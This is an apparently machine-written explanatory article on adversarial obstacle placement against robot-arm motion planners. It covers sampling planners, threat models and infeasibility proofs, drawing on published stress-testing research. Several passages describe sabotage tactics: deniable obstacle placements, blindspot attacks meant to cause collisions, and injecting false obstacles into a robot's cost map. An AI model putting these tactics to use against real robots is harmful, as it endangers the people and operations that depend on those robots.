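# Adversarial obstacle placement against robot motion planners

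## How a robot arm plans a motion, and how planning fails

A motion planner is software that computes a collision-free movement for a robot from a start to a goal. Adversarial obstacle placement means putting a few objects near the robot in positions that make this software fail. Researchers use such placements mainly as stress tests, because a planner that copes with ordinary clutter may still fail when someone arranges the objects to make planning as hard as possible. A saboteur could use the same placements to stop a robot without tampering with its software.

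A robot arm on a workbench has to reach a cup. The planner finds a movement in half a second, and the arm goes to the cup. Then someone sets a small box on the workbench, and the operator asks for the same movement again. This time the planner runs until its five-second time limit and reports failure. The box may have blocked every path to the cup, or there may still be a path that the planner did not find. The error message is the same in both cases, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how planners represent an arm and how they search.

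### Configuration space

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links with a motor at each joint. Each joint that can move independently adds one degree of freedom. An arm needs at least six to put its hand at any position and any angle within reach. Many research arms have seven, so that the elbow can swing while the hand stays still.

A list of all the joint angles, usually written q, determines where every part of the arm is. Roboticists call this list a configuration, and the set of all configurations is the configuration space, which has one dimension per joint. In this space, the whole arm is represented by a single point, and a movement is a curve. *Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Orthey, Chamzas and Kavraki, 2023) traces the idea's entry into robotics to the work of Tomás Lozano-Pérez around 1979.

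The obstacles need translating as well. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define the free space as

C_free = { q ∈ C | R(q) ∩ O = ∅ }

where C is the configuration space, R(q) is the part of the room that the robot fills at configuration q, and O is the part that the obstacles fill. For an arm, the free space also leaves out configurations in which the arm touches itself. Halperin, Kavraki and Solovey, in *Robotics*, add those that exceed the limits of a joint. Everything outside the free space is forbidden, and a planner has to find a continuous curve from start to goal that never enters the forbidden part.

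A small obstacle can block a much larger share of a robot arm's configuration space than of the area it can reach. For example, a two-joint arm might move flat over a table, with its shoulder fixed in the middle and an elbow joining two thin links, each 50 centimetres long. Its configuration space is a square with the shoulder angle along one side and the elbow angle along the other. If a round post 10 centimetres across stands with its centre 30 centimetres from the shoulder, the upper link hits it whenever the shoulder angle is within about 9.6 degrees of the post's direction (the arcsine of 5/30), whatever the elbow angle. The post therefore blocks a band about 19 degrees wide that runs across the square from one edge to the opposite edge. This band takes up more than 5 per cent of the configuration space, while the post covers a quarter of one per cent of the table area within reach.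 Configurations in which the forearm hits the post increase the blocked share further.

The position of the band matters more than its area. If the shoulder can turn full circle, the arm can still reach the far side of the post by going round the other way. But many real shoulder joints have a stop, and then the band cuts the square in two, so the arm can't move from one part to the other however it folds. If the post instead stands 80 centimetres from the shoulder, out of reach of the upper link, only the forearm can hit it. The forbidden region is then a slanted island that the arm can avoid by bending its elbow. UNC's *Configuration Space Visualization of a 2-D Robotic Manipulator* and Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Robot Motion with Obstacles* let readers move obstacles and watch the forbidden regions change.

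An arm with six or seven joints has more ways to avoid the post, since it can also lift its links over it. Objects still map to forbidden regions in the same way, but these regions have six or seven dimensions, so nobody can draw them.

### Planners that sample

A computer could divide the configuration space into small cells and search them. With 5-degree steps, a seven-joint arm whose joints all turn full circle would need 72⁷ cells, or about ten trillion. Exact algorithms, which always find a path or correctly report that none exists, are too complex for practical use, as Karaman and Frazzoli note in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* (2011).

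Most arm planners use sampling to avoid the difficulty of computing the free space. A sampling-based planner tries random configurations, runs a collision checker on each, and links the free ones into a path. The checker returns only yes or no, and according to Halperin and colleagues, these checks usually take up most of the running time.

The rapidly-exploring random tree, or RRT, starts with a tree that contains only the arm's current configuration. It then repeats four steps:

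1. Draw a random configuration from the whole configuration space.
2. Find the configuration in the tree that lies nearest to it.
3. Take a short step from that nearest configuration toward the random one.
4. Check the step for collisions. If it is free, add its end point to the tree; if not, discard it.

The search ends when a new end point is close enough to the goal, and the links from that point back to the root form the path. If no end point gets that close within a set number of rounds, the planner stops and reports failure. The tree spreads quickly because configurations at its edge have the most unexplored space around them, so a random draw is more likely to fall nearest to one of them.

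A common variant, RRT-Connect, grows a second tree from the goal and tries to join the two. It is the default in MoveIt, a widely used open-source package for robot arms (Kayser, *Optimization-based planning with STOMP*, 2023). Orthey and colleagues ran sampling-based planners 100 times on each of six arm problems. In one, a six-joint arm reached into a small shelf. In the largest, an arm and hand with 31 degrees of freedom moved from a dishwasher to a kitchen shelf. RRT-Connect had the best overall success rate and was the only planner to succeed every time on five of the six problems.

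The probabilistic roadmap, or PRM, does most of its computation before it receives a task. It draws many random configurations, discards those in collision, and tries to join each remaining one to its neighbours with a straight line in configuration space. The lines that pass a collision check become the edges of a graph, the roadmap. When a task arrives, the planner connects the start and the goal to the nearest points on the roadmap and runs a shortest-path search between them. One roadmap can serve many tasks in the same room, which suits a factory cell where little changes. A new object can invalidate many points and edges at once, and the planner then has to check them again or build a new roadmap.

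RRT and PRM are both probabilistically complete, which means that if a path exists, the chance of missing it tends to zero as the number of samples grows. Real planners stop after a limited number of samples, so they can still miss a path that exists. They have the most trouble when every path runs through a narrow passage that random samples seldom hit.

Optimisation-based planners, such as the well-known CHOMP and TrajOpt, start with a complete path, which may be as crude as a straight line through the obstacles. They give the path a penalty that rises with its length or jerkiness and with contact between arm and obstacles, then adjust the path step by step to lower that penalty. These methods quickly produce short, smooth paths and can often move a colliding path clear of an obstacle. But Orthey and colleagues point out that they find only the best path near the first guess, so they may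 finish with a colliding path even when a good one exists on the other side of the obstacle. Engineers often give an optimiser a path from a sampling-based planner to refine.

### Why some planners use all their time

An RRT stops at the first path it finds, which is often roundabout. Karaman and Frazzoli proved that, under mild conditions, a standard RRT's path almost surely never converges to the best one, even if the RRT keeps running, and that the standard PRM is not guaranteed to converge to it either. They introduced two variants that do converge, RRT* and PRM*. RRT* reconnects parts of its tree whenever a new configuration offers a shorter route. PRM* tries to link each configuration to every other one within a radius that shrinks as the roadmap fills up, no faster than in proportion to (log n / n)^(1/d) for n samples in d dimensions. At that rate, the average number of neighbours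 per configuration still grows slowly.

These planners can't confirm in finite time that a path is the shortest, so they need another rule for stopping. The Open Motion Planning Library (OMPL), the collection of planners that MoveIt uses, lets the user set a path length that is short enough to stop at. According to OMPL's *Optimal Planning Tutorial*, the default is zero, so the planner runs until its time limit and returns the best path it has found. OMPL's *Available Planners* describes a different stopping rule for users who want only a first path.

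*Occluding the Solution Space* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect. In one of its simulated scenes, with one to five randomly placed boxes and a 5-second limit, RRT and PRM* both succeeded in at least 94 per cent of attempts. RRT took about half a second on average, while PRM* took more than 4.8 seconds. A five-second run therefore suggests a problem when the planner is RRT, but is normal for PRM*.

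### Measuring a task and a path

A robot hand can pick up a cup from any of a range of poses around it, and this range is the goal region. Tang and colleagues write it as a set G of acceptable hand poses. The planner may end at any configuration q for which FK(q) lies in G, where FK (forward kinematics) is the calculation that turns joint angles into a hand pose. Having a goal region rather than a single goal pose makes planning easier and obstruction harder, because an object that blocks one grasp may leave others open.

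The planning success rate is the share of attempts that return a valid path within the time limit. Sampling-based planners draw different random configurations on each attempt, so a single attempt is not a reliable measure. Tang and colleagues therefore averaged the results of 500 attempts for each combination of scene, planner and obstacle set. The rate also depends on the time limit, since the same planner in the same scene may succeed more often with a minute than with five seconds.

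The swept volume of a movement is all the space that any part of the arm passes through. An object blocks the movement if and only if it intrudes on this volume. An object near the shoulder may therefore block many movements at once, because the links pass through that space repeatedly.

Clearance is the distance between the arm and the nearest obstacle, and the clearance of a path is the smallest value along it. Some authors instead measure clearance in joint angles, as the distance in configuration space to the nearest collision. A small clearance in joint angles can correspond to a large physical distance, because a small turn of the shoulder moves an outstretched hand a long way.

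Manipulability describes how freely the hand can move from a given configuration. The calculation starts from the Jacobian J, a matrix that converts joint speeds into the velocity of the hand. For a seven-joint arm it has seven columns, one per joint, and six rows, of which three give the hand's motion through space and three its rotation. Yoshikawa's index is

m(q) = √det(J(q) J(q)ᵀ)

If the joint speeds can take any values up to some fixed total size, the possible hand velocities fill an ellipsoid, and m is proportional to its volume. For the two-joint arm, counting only the position of the hand, m is the product of the two link lengths and the sine of the elbow angle. With links of half a metre, m is 0.25 when the elbow makes a right angle and about 0.04 when the arm is 10 degrees from straight. At full stretch m is zero, because neither joint can move the hand toward or away from the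 shoulder at that instant. Such a configuration is called a singularity. Near a singularity, the joints may have to turn very fast to move the hand slightly.

A basic RRT uses neither clearance nor manipulability. Its collision checker accepts any collision-free configuration, even one that is one millimetre from an obstacle.

### Four outcomes

When someone adds the box and the operator asks for a new plan, there are four ways in which things can go badly.

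| Outcome | Does a collision-free path exist? | Planner's answer | Counts toward the planning success rate as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct failure | No | Failure | Failure |
| Missed path | Yes | Failure | Failure |
| Poor but valid path | Yes | A path | Success |
| Collision from a wrong map | Yes on the map, perhaps not in the room | A path | Success, unless the test also runs the path |

A correct failure occurs when the task is infeasible, as with the post that cuts off one side of the two-joint arm's configuration space. More computing time cannot help, so someone has to move the obstacle or the robot. Standard sampling-based planners cannot determine that a problem has no solution, as Halperin and colleagues point out, so they keep sampling until they reach the limit.

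A path may be missed because an RRT's random samples did not land in the remaining gap in time, a roadmap has no points there, or an optimiser started on the wrong side of the box. A second attempt, a longer time limit or a different planner may succeed. If the scene has not changed, one valid path proves that the task was feasible and that every earlier failure was a missed path. Even a long run of failures does not prove that the task is infeasible.

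An arm that follows a poor but valid path still reaches the cup. Kayser observes that RRT-Connect can return paths that are surprisingly long or close to collision even where a simple solution seems to exist. MoveIt uses the rest of its time limit to shorten and smooth the path, which helps to a limited extent. An added box can make such paths worse without lowering the success rate, by forcing the arm through a detour, a tight gap or a nearly singular posture.

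A planner can also return a path that looks safe but ends in a collision because the robot's map was wrong. The basic planning problem assumes a known room in which nothing moves. If someone puts down the box after the camera has recorded the scene, or if the box is hidden behind something else, the planner works from a map that does not include it. Reusing a saved roadmap carries a similar risk because, according to MoveIt's *OMPL Planner* documentation, some planners do not check whether the roadmap still matches the surroundings.

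A robot arm can hit an obstacle even when its map is accurate. MoveIt checks a movement only at separate configurations along the way, and the user sets the spacing between them. Wide spacing makes the planner faster, but the planner can then miss small or narrow objects. For example, it may miss a thin rod where it would detect a wider box of the same height.

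## What the attacker knows, what it can query and what it can place

An attacker who knows the spacing between a planner's collision checks can choose a rod thin enough to fit between two of them, without having to guess the thickness. Any figure for how easily obstacles defeat a planner therefore depends on assumptions about the attacker. Security researchers call a full set of these assumptions a threat model.

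*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper is about machine-learning systems, but the same division suits planners. It calls for a threat model even when security is not the motive, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker without limits could make every planner fail by filling the workspace with obstacles.

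A tester might imagine an attacker because an attacker searches for failures directly, while random tests can easily miss rare ones. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure.

For obstacle placement, it helps to separate what the attacker can find out from what it can change. A threat model then has four parts:

- the goal, which is the kind of failure that the attacker wants;
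- knowledge, which is what it knows at the outset about the robot, the room, the task and the planner;
- access, which is what the planner or the robot reveals when the attacker probes it;
- the permitted action, which is what it may change, by how much and where.

An attacker's knowledge and capabilities both come in degrees when the target is a motion planner. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) observes that studies often treat them as either present or absent. An attacker may know the arm's dimensions from the manufacturer's documents, have a rough idea of the room from a photograph, and know nothing about the planner's time limit. Attacks that differ in any of these respects test different things, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, warns against comparing success rates across threat models.

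### Four goals

The attacker's simplest goal is to leave the robot without a plan, either by blocking every path or by making the planner miss the paths that remain. Tang and colleagues count only the first as success in their formal definition. A saboteur who wants the arm to stand idle may not care which happens, but the second is less dependable because the planner may find a path on a retry.

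An attacker can delay a robot by slowing its planning or by making it travel farther. Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, used a moving obstacle to make an optimiser need more iterations. Robots that plan in real time often have a fixed limit on computing time, so planning fails if it takes too long. Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, instead tried to make a robot take a longer route. Their planner still returns a valid path, so its success rate need not fall. They add that the attacker could steer the robot through a chosen point, for instance to steal from a delivery robot.

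An attacker who wants a collision needs the planner to find a path using an incorrect map, so the attacker puts an obstacle where the robot's sensors can't detect it. *Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners* (Wu, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024), summarised in Civic and Responsible AI's *RAI and Robotics*, calls this a blindspot attack.

Entrapment means getting a robot into a place it cannot leave. It mostly concerns mobile robots that replan as they move, because an attacker can exploit how they steer around obstacles. Someone could similarly trap a robot arm by closing off a shelf while its hand is inside.

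NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term "availability breakdown" for attacks that deny people timely use of an AI system and "integrity violation" for attacks that make the system work against its purpose. Under these definitions, a missing plan, a delay or a trapped robot would be an availability breakdown, and a collision would be an integrity violation.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the attacker can use | What it cannot see | Names in the literature |
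|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The planner's code, cost function and parameters | Perhaps the random numbers of the next attempt | White-box |
| Query access | The planner's answers to scenes that the attacker submits | How the planner reached its answers | Black-box, oracle access |
| Observation only | The robot's movements around obstacles that are really there | The answers to scenes that nobody has staged | Black-box |
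| No query | The geometry of the arm, the room and the task | Any response from the planner or the robot | Black-box, no-box, planner-agnostic |

Query access and observation differ mainly in how fast the attacker can learn. An attacker who can query the planner can use software to submit thousands of imaginary scenes overnight. One who can only observe the robot has to move a real object, wait for the robot to act and watch what it does. If the robot stays still, the attacker may not know whether the planner failed or the robot had no task.

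Three of the four levels are called "black-box". NIST defines a black-box attacker as one with minimal or no knowledge of the system and possibly query access. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for an attacker who doesn't know the system's details but can query it. Vemprala and Kapoor use it for an attacker who only watches the target move. In *white box and black box adversarial attacks to obstacle avoidance*, the black-box attacker is a robot that learns by interacting with its victim, without full knowledge of how the two affect each other.

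Tang and colleagues' black-box attacker cannot query the planner at all, because they consider such "oracle-like access" impractical for black-box security tests. An attack that queries the planner can therefore be black-box by NIST's definition but not by theirs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses "no-box" for an attacker with neither knowledge nor direct access. That term doesn't quite fit Tang and colleagues' attacker either, because their attacker knows a good deal about the robot. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023) write of "black-box planners", using the term to describe the planner under attack.

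*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) labels attacks with and without queries as black-box, but its table has a separate column for whether each attack queries the victim. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists each item that a defender might reveal or keep secret, including the form of the answers to queries, instead of using these labels. For a motion planner, such a list would include the algorithm, its settings, the time limit, the random seed and the map. It would also specify whether a query returns only success or failure, or the path and the planning time as well.

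The term "planner-agnostic" is also ambiguous. It describes an attack computed without consulting a planner, but it can be read to mean that the attack works against many planners. Only testing can show whether an attack transfers between planners.

### The rules of placement

Tang and colleagues write the attack as a change to the scene. E is the original scene, and the attacker adds M obstacles o₁ to o_M, whose positions and other properties are the parameters θ:

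E_θ = E ∪ { o₁(θ₁), …, o_M(θ_M) }

The attack succeeds if, in the new scene E_θ, no collision-free path leads from the start configuration to any configuration that puts the hand in the goal region G. Three constraints limit the placement:

1. The attacker may add at most M obstacles.
2. Each obstacle is a simple shape, such as a box or a sphere, with a maximum size.
3. Each obstacle must stand in free space inside a permitted search region, at a minimum distance from the arm's start configuration and from the goal region.

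The third constraint rules out trivial attacks. Without it, the attacker could put a box where the hand has to go, and the tester would learn nothing about the route from the failure.

In the simulations, the attacker had one, three or five boxes, each a cube with 5-centimetre edges. Five cubes have a total volume of 0.625 litres. The centre of each box had to be more than 10 centimetres from the start configuration and the goal region, and within a corridor of radius 30 centimetres between the start position and the goal. The attacker could therefore place a box near the shoulder, often the most obstructive spot, only if that spot lay in the corridor. The centres of any two boxes had to be at least 5 centimetres apart, so two boxes could stand face to face and act as one larger box.

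The attacker in this model knows the arm's kinematics, meaning the lengths of its links and how its joints move them, and the shape of every part that could hit something. It sees the original scene and knows the task. It is not allowed to query the victim's planner or simulate the full planning process while it computes the placement. It can compute which arm configurations would touch an obstacle, since that requires only geometry.

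So this attacker knows the task well but does not know the planner. The dimensions of a commercial arm are often public. The start configuration and goal region are harder to learn, and they matter more to the attack than the planner's code does. In a factory cell where an arm repeats one movement all day, anyone can learn both by watching for a few minutes. In a kitchen, the attacker may not know which cup the robot will be told to pick up next, and would then have to spread its few obstacles over many possible tasks.

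In the trial with a real arm, the attacker knew even more. Tang and colleagues computed the obstacle positions on a three-dimensional mesh built from the same camera images as the planner's scene. An outsider would have to make a separate map, with its own errors.

In other threat models, the attacker also knows the task in detail. Vemprala and Kapoor's attacker has the same full map as its target and always knows where the target is. Szvoren and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the map, the robot's current position and its destination. They justify this by arguing that robots work repeatedly in the same surroundings.

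### Is query access realistic?

Tang and colleagues avoid queries because they consider query access unrealistic and don't want an attack that fits one planner's quirks too closely. The first reason is harder to defend than the second, which is reasonable because a placement tuned to one planner's responses may leave a gap that another planner finds easily.

MoveIt and OMPL are open source, and Tang and colleagues ran their simulations on both. An attacker can install the same software on a laptop, load a model of the arm, rebuild the scene and test any number of placements without going near the victim's robot. Vemprala and Kapoor wrote that an adversary would rarely have access to the internals of a target's planner, but they tested their attack on two planners with open-source implementations. Pan and colleagues call query access realistic where a company ships customers a working copy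 of its system or offers it as an online service.

Research on machine-learning security also tends to assume a better-informed attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends that any convincing threat model give the attacker query access and knowledge of the model's architecture and training algorithm. Carlini and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a defender should assume the enemy knows how the system works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, but it should be easy to replace and an attacker should not be able to extract it by querying the system.

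An attacker with a copy of the software still lacks the victim's settings, random seed and map.

The settings include the choice of planner, the time limit, the spacing between collision checks and any safety margin around the arm. An attacker can guess that the operator kept the defaults, such as RRT-Connect in MoveIt. It can also test each placement against a range of likely settings and keep the one that works against most of them.

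A sampling-based planner generates its random configurations from a number called the random seed. If the planner picks a new seed for every attempt, the seed is a secret of the kind that Carlini and colleagues accept. The attacker can't predict the next attempt, but it can estimate the success rate by running its copy of the planner several hundred times. Retries then help the defender. If the obstacles cut the success rate to 50 per cent and each attempt is independent, ten attempts would all fail about once in a thousand times.

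A fixed seed removes this protection. The planner will usually repeat the same search in the same scene, so an attacker who knows the seed can look for an obstacle placement that makes the planner fail with that seed. Rerunning the planner would not help the operator until the seed or the scene changed.

An attacker needs an accurate map whether or not it can make queries, because a centimetre can decide whether the arm fits through a gap. Tang and colleagues assume their attacker, which cannot make queries, has such a map. Not having the victim's map is therefore no reason to prefer their threat model to one with queries.

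The objection to queries is stronger when the attacker cannot get a copy of the planner. A company may run its own planner only on its own machines, or keep the parameters of a learned policy private. The attacker would then have to query the victim's system directly, either by breaking into the computer, which would also allow simpler kinds of sabotage, or by staging each scene with real objects in view of the people who work there. An attacker in a hurry may also prefer a method that needs no queries, since a search that runs the planner at every step takes time.

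None of this secrecy matters in a stress test, because the developer owns the planner and can query it freely. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness against an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness against one without it, but not the reverse. A developer who wants to know the worst case therefore has no reason to do without queries.

In Tang and colleagues' comparison, their no-query attack did better overall than attacks that consulted a planner. Gilmer and colleagues call it a "hardness inversion" when a system looks more robust against a strictly stronger attacker. They regard this as a sign of an incomplete evaluation, because a stronger attacker can always imitate a weaker one. An attacker with queries and the same knowledge of the arm could start with the no-query placement and use the planner's output to improve it. The comparison therefore shows how the tested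 query-based methods performed, but not how much a better method could gain from queries.

### Real objects and false ones

An attacker may be permitted actions other than adding objects. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) changes the shape of the object that the robot handles, and Sadeghi and colleagues introduce errors into what a car's planner perceives. Even adding an obstacle need not involve a physical object. The planner's collision checker tests paths only against the map, so a false box in the map can have the same effect on the plan as a real box on the workbench.

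To place a real box, an attacker has to reach the workspace or have the box delivered there. The robot's sensors must detect the box, because an undetected one may cause a collision instead of a planning failure. The box also needs physical support, which Tang and colleagues' constraints do not require. In their trial with a real arm, they mounted the boxes rigidly. A visitor who can only set things down on a table has fewer positions to choose from, so the worst placement a computer finds may not be possible for them.

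To place a false obstacle, the attacker must break into the robot's software. Szvoren and colleagues assume that the attacker uses malicious software or a man-in-the-middle attack, in which it intercepts and alters messages between parts of the system. The attacker adds the obstacle to the cost map, the grid that tells the planner which places to avoid. A false obstacle needs no physical support and can vanish without leaving a trace in the room, but anyone watching may notice the robot steering around empty floor. If the software refreshes its map from the sensors, the obstacle may also disappear unless the attacker keeps writing it back.

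Real and false boxes also cause different failures. If real boxes block every path, the arm cannot reach the cup until someone moves them. If false boxes block every path, the planner correctly reports that its map contains no path, though one still exists in the room. Clearing the map would let the planner find it, but running the planner for longer would not.

An attacker who can write to the robot's map has more power than one who can only place a physical object, such as a box, because map access might also allow the attacker to erase a real obstacle and cause a collision. Pan and colleagues similarly distinguish the attackers they study, who do not control the robot, from stronger attackers who could compromise its software.

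Both kinds of attacker may have an easier option. In a much-studied attack on self-driving cars, small changes to a stop sign fool the car's vision system. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Similarly, a person standing next to a robot arm can unplug it, press the emergency stop or put a large crate in front of it. Malicious software on the robot's computer could shut the planner down.

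A calculated placement beats these methods only if the attacker benefits from keeping it small or hard to recognise. Gilmer and colleagues mention two such benefits, deniability and later detection. A misplaced parcel looks like an accident, and staff may spend hours checking the robot before they think of moving the parcel. The attacker may also be limited to small objects, for example if it can only send goods through a warehouse and never enters it. Szvoren and colleagues' attacker adds a single false obstacle to delay the robot, because a late robot attracts less attention than a stationary one.

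Five-centimetre boxes on rigid mounts would be hard to pass off as clutter, so they suit a laboratory test, where nobody has to be deceived, better than sabotage. A saboteur who wanted to avoid suspicion would need everyday objects in believable places, and Tang and colleagues' three constraints require neither.

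## Theory: blocked paths, hard-to-find paths and proofs that no path exists

Under Tang and colleagues' formal definition, an attack succeeds only if no collision-free path remains. A planner that runs out of time cannot confirm this, which requires a proof about the arm's configuration space. Programs can now construct such proofs for arms with up to six joints, but how finely they examine the space limits what they can prove.

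### What a timeout shows

RRT and PRM are probabilistically complete, but that property applies only to tasks that have a solution. A timeout therefore does not prove that no path exists, as Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2025) point out in *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility*. Probabilistic completeness also does not specify how many samples are needed before a failure is convincing evidence that no path exists. That number depends on the shape of the free space, which is unknown during planning.

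In one simulation, a four-joint arm had to grasp an object on a shelf, and two blocks closed off every path to it. Removing one block opened a narrow passage, but RRT-Connect still took almost two minutes on average to find a path. With a five-second limit, it would probably have reported failure in both scenes, although the task was infeasible only with both blocks in place.

### Narrow passages

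A narrow passage is a small part of the free space that every path from start to goal has to cross. A toy model shows how hard it can be to find. Suppose that the passage takes up a fraction p of the configuration space and that the planner succeeds as soon as one random sample lands in it. Each sample misses with probability 1 − p, so the chance that at least one of N independent samples succeeds is

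P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.00001, the planner succeeds about 10 per cent of the time with 10,000 samples and about 63 per cent with 100,000. It needs about 460,000 samples for a 99 per cent chance. Ten attempts with 10,000 samples each are equivalent to one with 100,000, so nine retries raise the chance of success from about 10 to 63 per cent.

The fraction p can fall steeply as the number of joints rises. If the passage spans a tenth of each joint's range, it fills 1/100 of the configuration space for a two-joint arm, 1/100,000 for a five-joint arm and 1/10,000,000 for a seven-joint arm. If an attacker shifts a box and halves the passage's width in all seven directions, p is divided by 128. The path still exists, but the planner needs about 128 times as many samples for the same chance of finding it.

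The formula also gives an upper limit on p after a run of failures. If N samples have all missed, p is less than about 3/N, with 95 per cent confidence. After 100,000 misses, a passage that fills more than 0.00003 of the space is unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible. More samples lower this limit but never bring it to zero.

Real planners can do worse or better than the model. An RRT first has to reach the mouth of the passage, and may then need several well-placed samples to get through. But some planners concentrate their samples near obstacles, where narrow passages lie. Also, if a passage restricts only two or three joints, p is much larger than in the example.

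### Separating the start from the goal

Proving that no path exists requires finding a barrier between the start and the goal. *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning* (Rath, Jindal and Thomas, 2026) states this principle as a lemma. Let C be the configuration space, C_obs the obstacle region, which contains every configuration in collision, and S a closed set (one that includes its own boundary) inside C_obs. If the start and the goal lie in different connected pieces of C \ S, the space left after removing S, then no collision-free path joins them.

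The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose that a collision-free path from start to goal did exist.
2. It would never enter C_obs, so it would never touch S, which lies inside C_obs.
3. It would then join the start to the goal within C \ S, where they lie in different pieces, which is impossible.

For the two-joint arm with a post 30 centimetres from its shoulder and a stop in the shoulder joint, S can be the set of all configurations in which the shoulder points straight at the post. This set is a single line down the middle of the blocked band, and the proof doesn't require knowing the rest of the obstacle region. Without the stop, the proof would need a second line, for example from another post behind the arm.

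Sung and Stone (2023) observe in *Motion Planning (In)feasibility Detection using a Prior Roadmap* that a path is a one-dimensional curve, while a barrier in a d-dimensional configuration space has d − 1 dimensions. Proving that no path exists therefore takes far more computation than finding one. At 5-degree spacing, a movement that turns one joint full circle passes through 72 configurations. A flat barrier across the configuration space of a seven-joint arm, at the same spacing, contains 72⁶, or about 140 billion. The whole barrier must lie in the obstacle region, because a path could pass through a single hole.

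Sung and Stone's own method looks for a cut in a roadmap, a kind of barrier that takes less computation to find. A cut is a set of edges in collision whose removal disconnects the start from the goal. The method alternates between the most probable path and the most probable cut, checking the edges of each until it finds a path whose edges are all free of collisions or a cut whose edges are all in collision. With a finite roadmap, such a cut proves only that the roadmap contains no path. The arm may still be able to move between the roadmap's points in ways that none of its edges represent.

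### Learning a barrier or tracing one

Li and Dantam (2024), in *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs*, let a program guess the barrier and then check the guess. The program runs alongside a PRM planner and uses the planner's samples as data:

1. It sorts the samples into those that the planner can connect to the start (or the goal) and all the others.
2. It trains a classifier, a support vector machine, to draw a boundary between the two groups. The boundary is the set where a function M(q) equals zero, and M has opposite signs at the start and the goal.
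3. It divides the configuration space into small simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles, and finds the points where their edges cross the boundary.
4. It checks the arm for collisions at all these points. If every point is in collision, the boundary serves as the proof. Otherwise the collision-free points go back to the planner as new samples, and the program trains the classifier again.

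If a path exists, the planner can find it in the meantime, and the collision-free points help it do so. The combined program is asymptotically complete, meaning that, given enough time, it returns either a path or a proof that no path exists.

Rath and colleagues trace the surfaces of the obstacles instead of relying on a guess. Their program computes a signed distance for each configuration, which is positive when the arm is clear of every obstacle, zero when it just touches one and negative when they overlap. It first checks 1,000 points on the straight line from start to goal in configuration space. If no path exists, this line must cross an obstacle boundary. From each crossing, the program traces the boundary outward through neighbouring simplices. It then draws one ray from the start and another from the goal, and counts how often each crosses the traced surfaces. Whether the count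 is odd or even shows whether the point is inside or outside a closed surface. The program also records which object the arm touches at each crossing, so it can list the objects that form the barrier.

Thomas and colleagues use a grid in which all cells begin as free, and the program marks those where a sampled configuration collides. If the second link hits something, every configuration with the same first two joint angles must also collide, so the program marks all of them without further checks. After each batch of samples, it groups the free cells into connected regions, and it stops when the start and the goal are in different regions.

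| Method | Joints in the proof | Test scenes | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Dantam | 5 | Two | 8 and 22 seconds |
| Li and Dantam | 6 | Two | 58 and 59 seconds |
| Rath and colleagues | 4 | Five | 3 to 7 seconds |
| Rath and colleagues | 5 | Three | 82 to 261 seconds |
| Thomas and colleagues | 4 | Three | 1 to 136 seconds |
| Thomas and colleagues | 5 | Two | 6 to 364 seconds |
| Thomas and colleagues | 3, for arms with 6 and 7 | Two | 5 to 46 seconds |

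The times are only roughly comparable because the hardware and scenes differ. Li and Dantam used a desktop computer with a graphics processor, Rath and colleagues a smaller graphics processor, and Thomas and colleagues an ordinary laptop. Rath and colleagues' abstract gives "under four minutes" for five joints, but two of their three scenes took slightly longer. They report that their program was about twice as fast with five joints as their own re-implementation of Li and Dantam's 2023 method. They did not compare their program with the 2024 version, which runs on a graphics processor.

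### How far the proofs depend on resolution

The lemma is exact, but the programs that apply it examine the configuration space at a limited number of points. If the points are too far apart, a program can treat an open passage as closed. It then certifies a feasible task as infeasible, and a tester would record the planner's failure to find an existing path as correct.

Rath and colleagues demonstrate this error on an obstacle region they defined with a formula. With a spacing parameter of 0.1, their program traced the boundary correctly. At 0.3, it traced a narrow region wrongly and reported a barrier that did not exist. They give a rule for the largest safe spacing in each robot scene but leave its proof to future work. For a scene with a PackBot arm under a table, the rule gives 0.101, barely above the 0.1 they used.

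A coarse grid can also err in the other direction. In a two-joint example by Thomas and colleagues, a grid with 10-degree steps correctly kept the start and the goal apart. At 20 degrees the goal landed inside an obstacle, and at 30 degrees all the free regions merged, so that the infeasible task looked feasible. To avoid both kinds of error, they require each step in joint angle to satisfy

‖Δq‖ < min(w, d) / ‖J‖

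where w is the thickness of the thinnest obstacle, d is the smallest gap between two obstacles, and ‖J‖ is the largest distance that any point on the arm can move per unit of joint motion.

This condition is hard to meet for the 5-centimetre boxes in Tang and colleagues' simulations. If an arm reaches one metre, turning its shoulder by one radian moves an outstretched hand along a one-metre arc, so the steps have to be smaller than 0.05 radians, or about 2.9 degrees. A grid with such steps for seven joints that turn full circle would have about 500 trillion cells. If two boxes stand a centimetre apart, the steps have to be smaller than 0.6 degrees.

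Li and Dantam's check also has limited resolution, since it tests the learned boundary only at the crossing points. Their program replaces the arm with spheres, which they describe in one place as enclosing the arm and in another as inscribed in it. A barrier that stops inscribed spheres also stops the arm, but enclosing spheres might not fit through a gap that the real arm could pass through.

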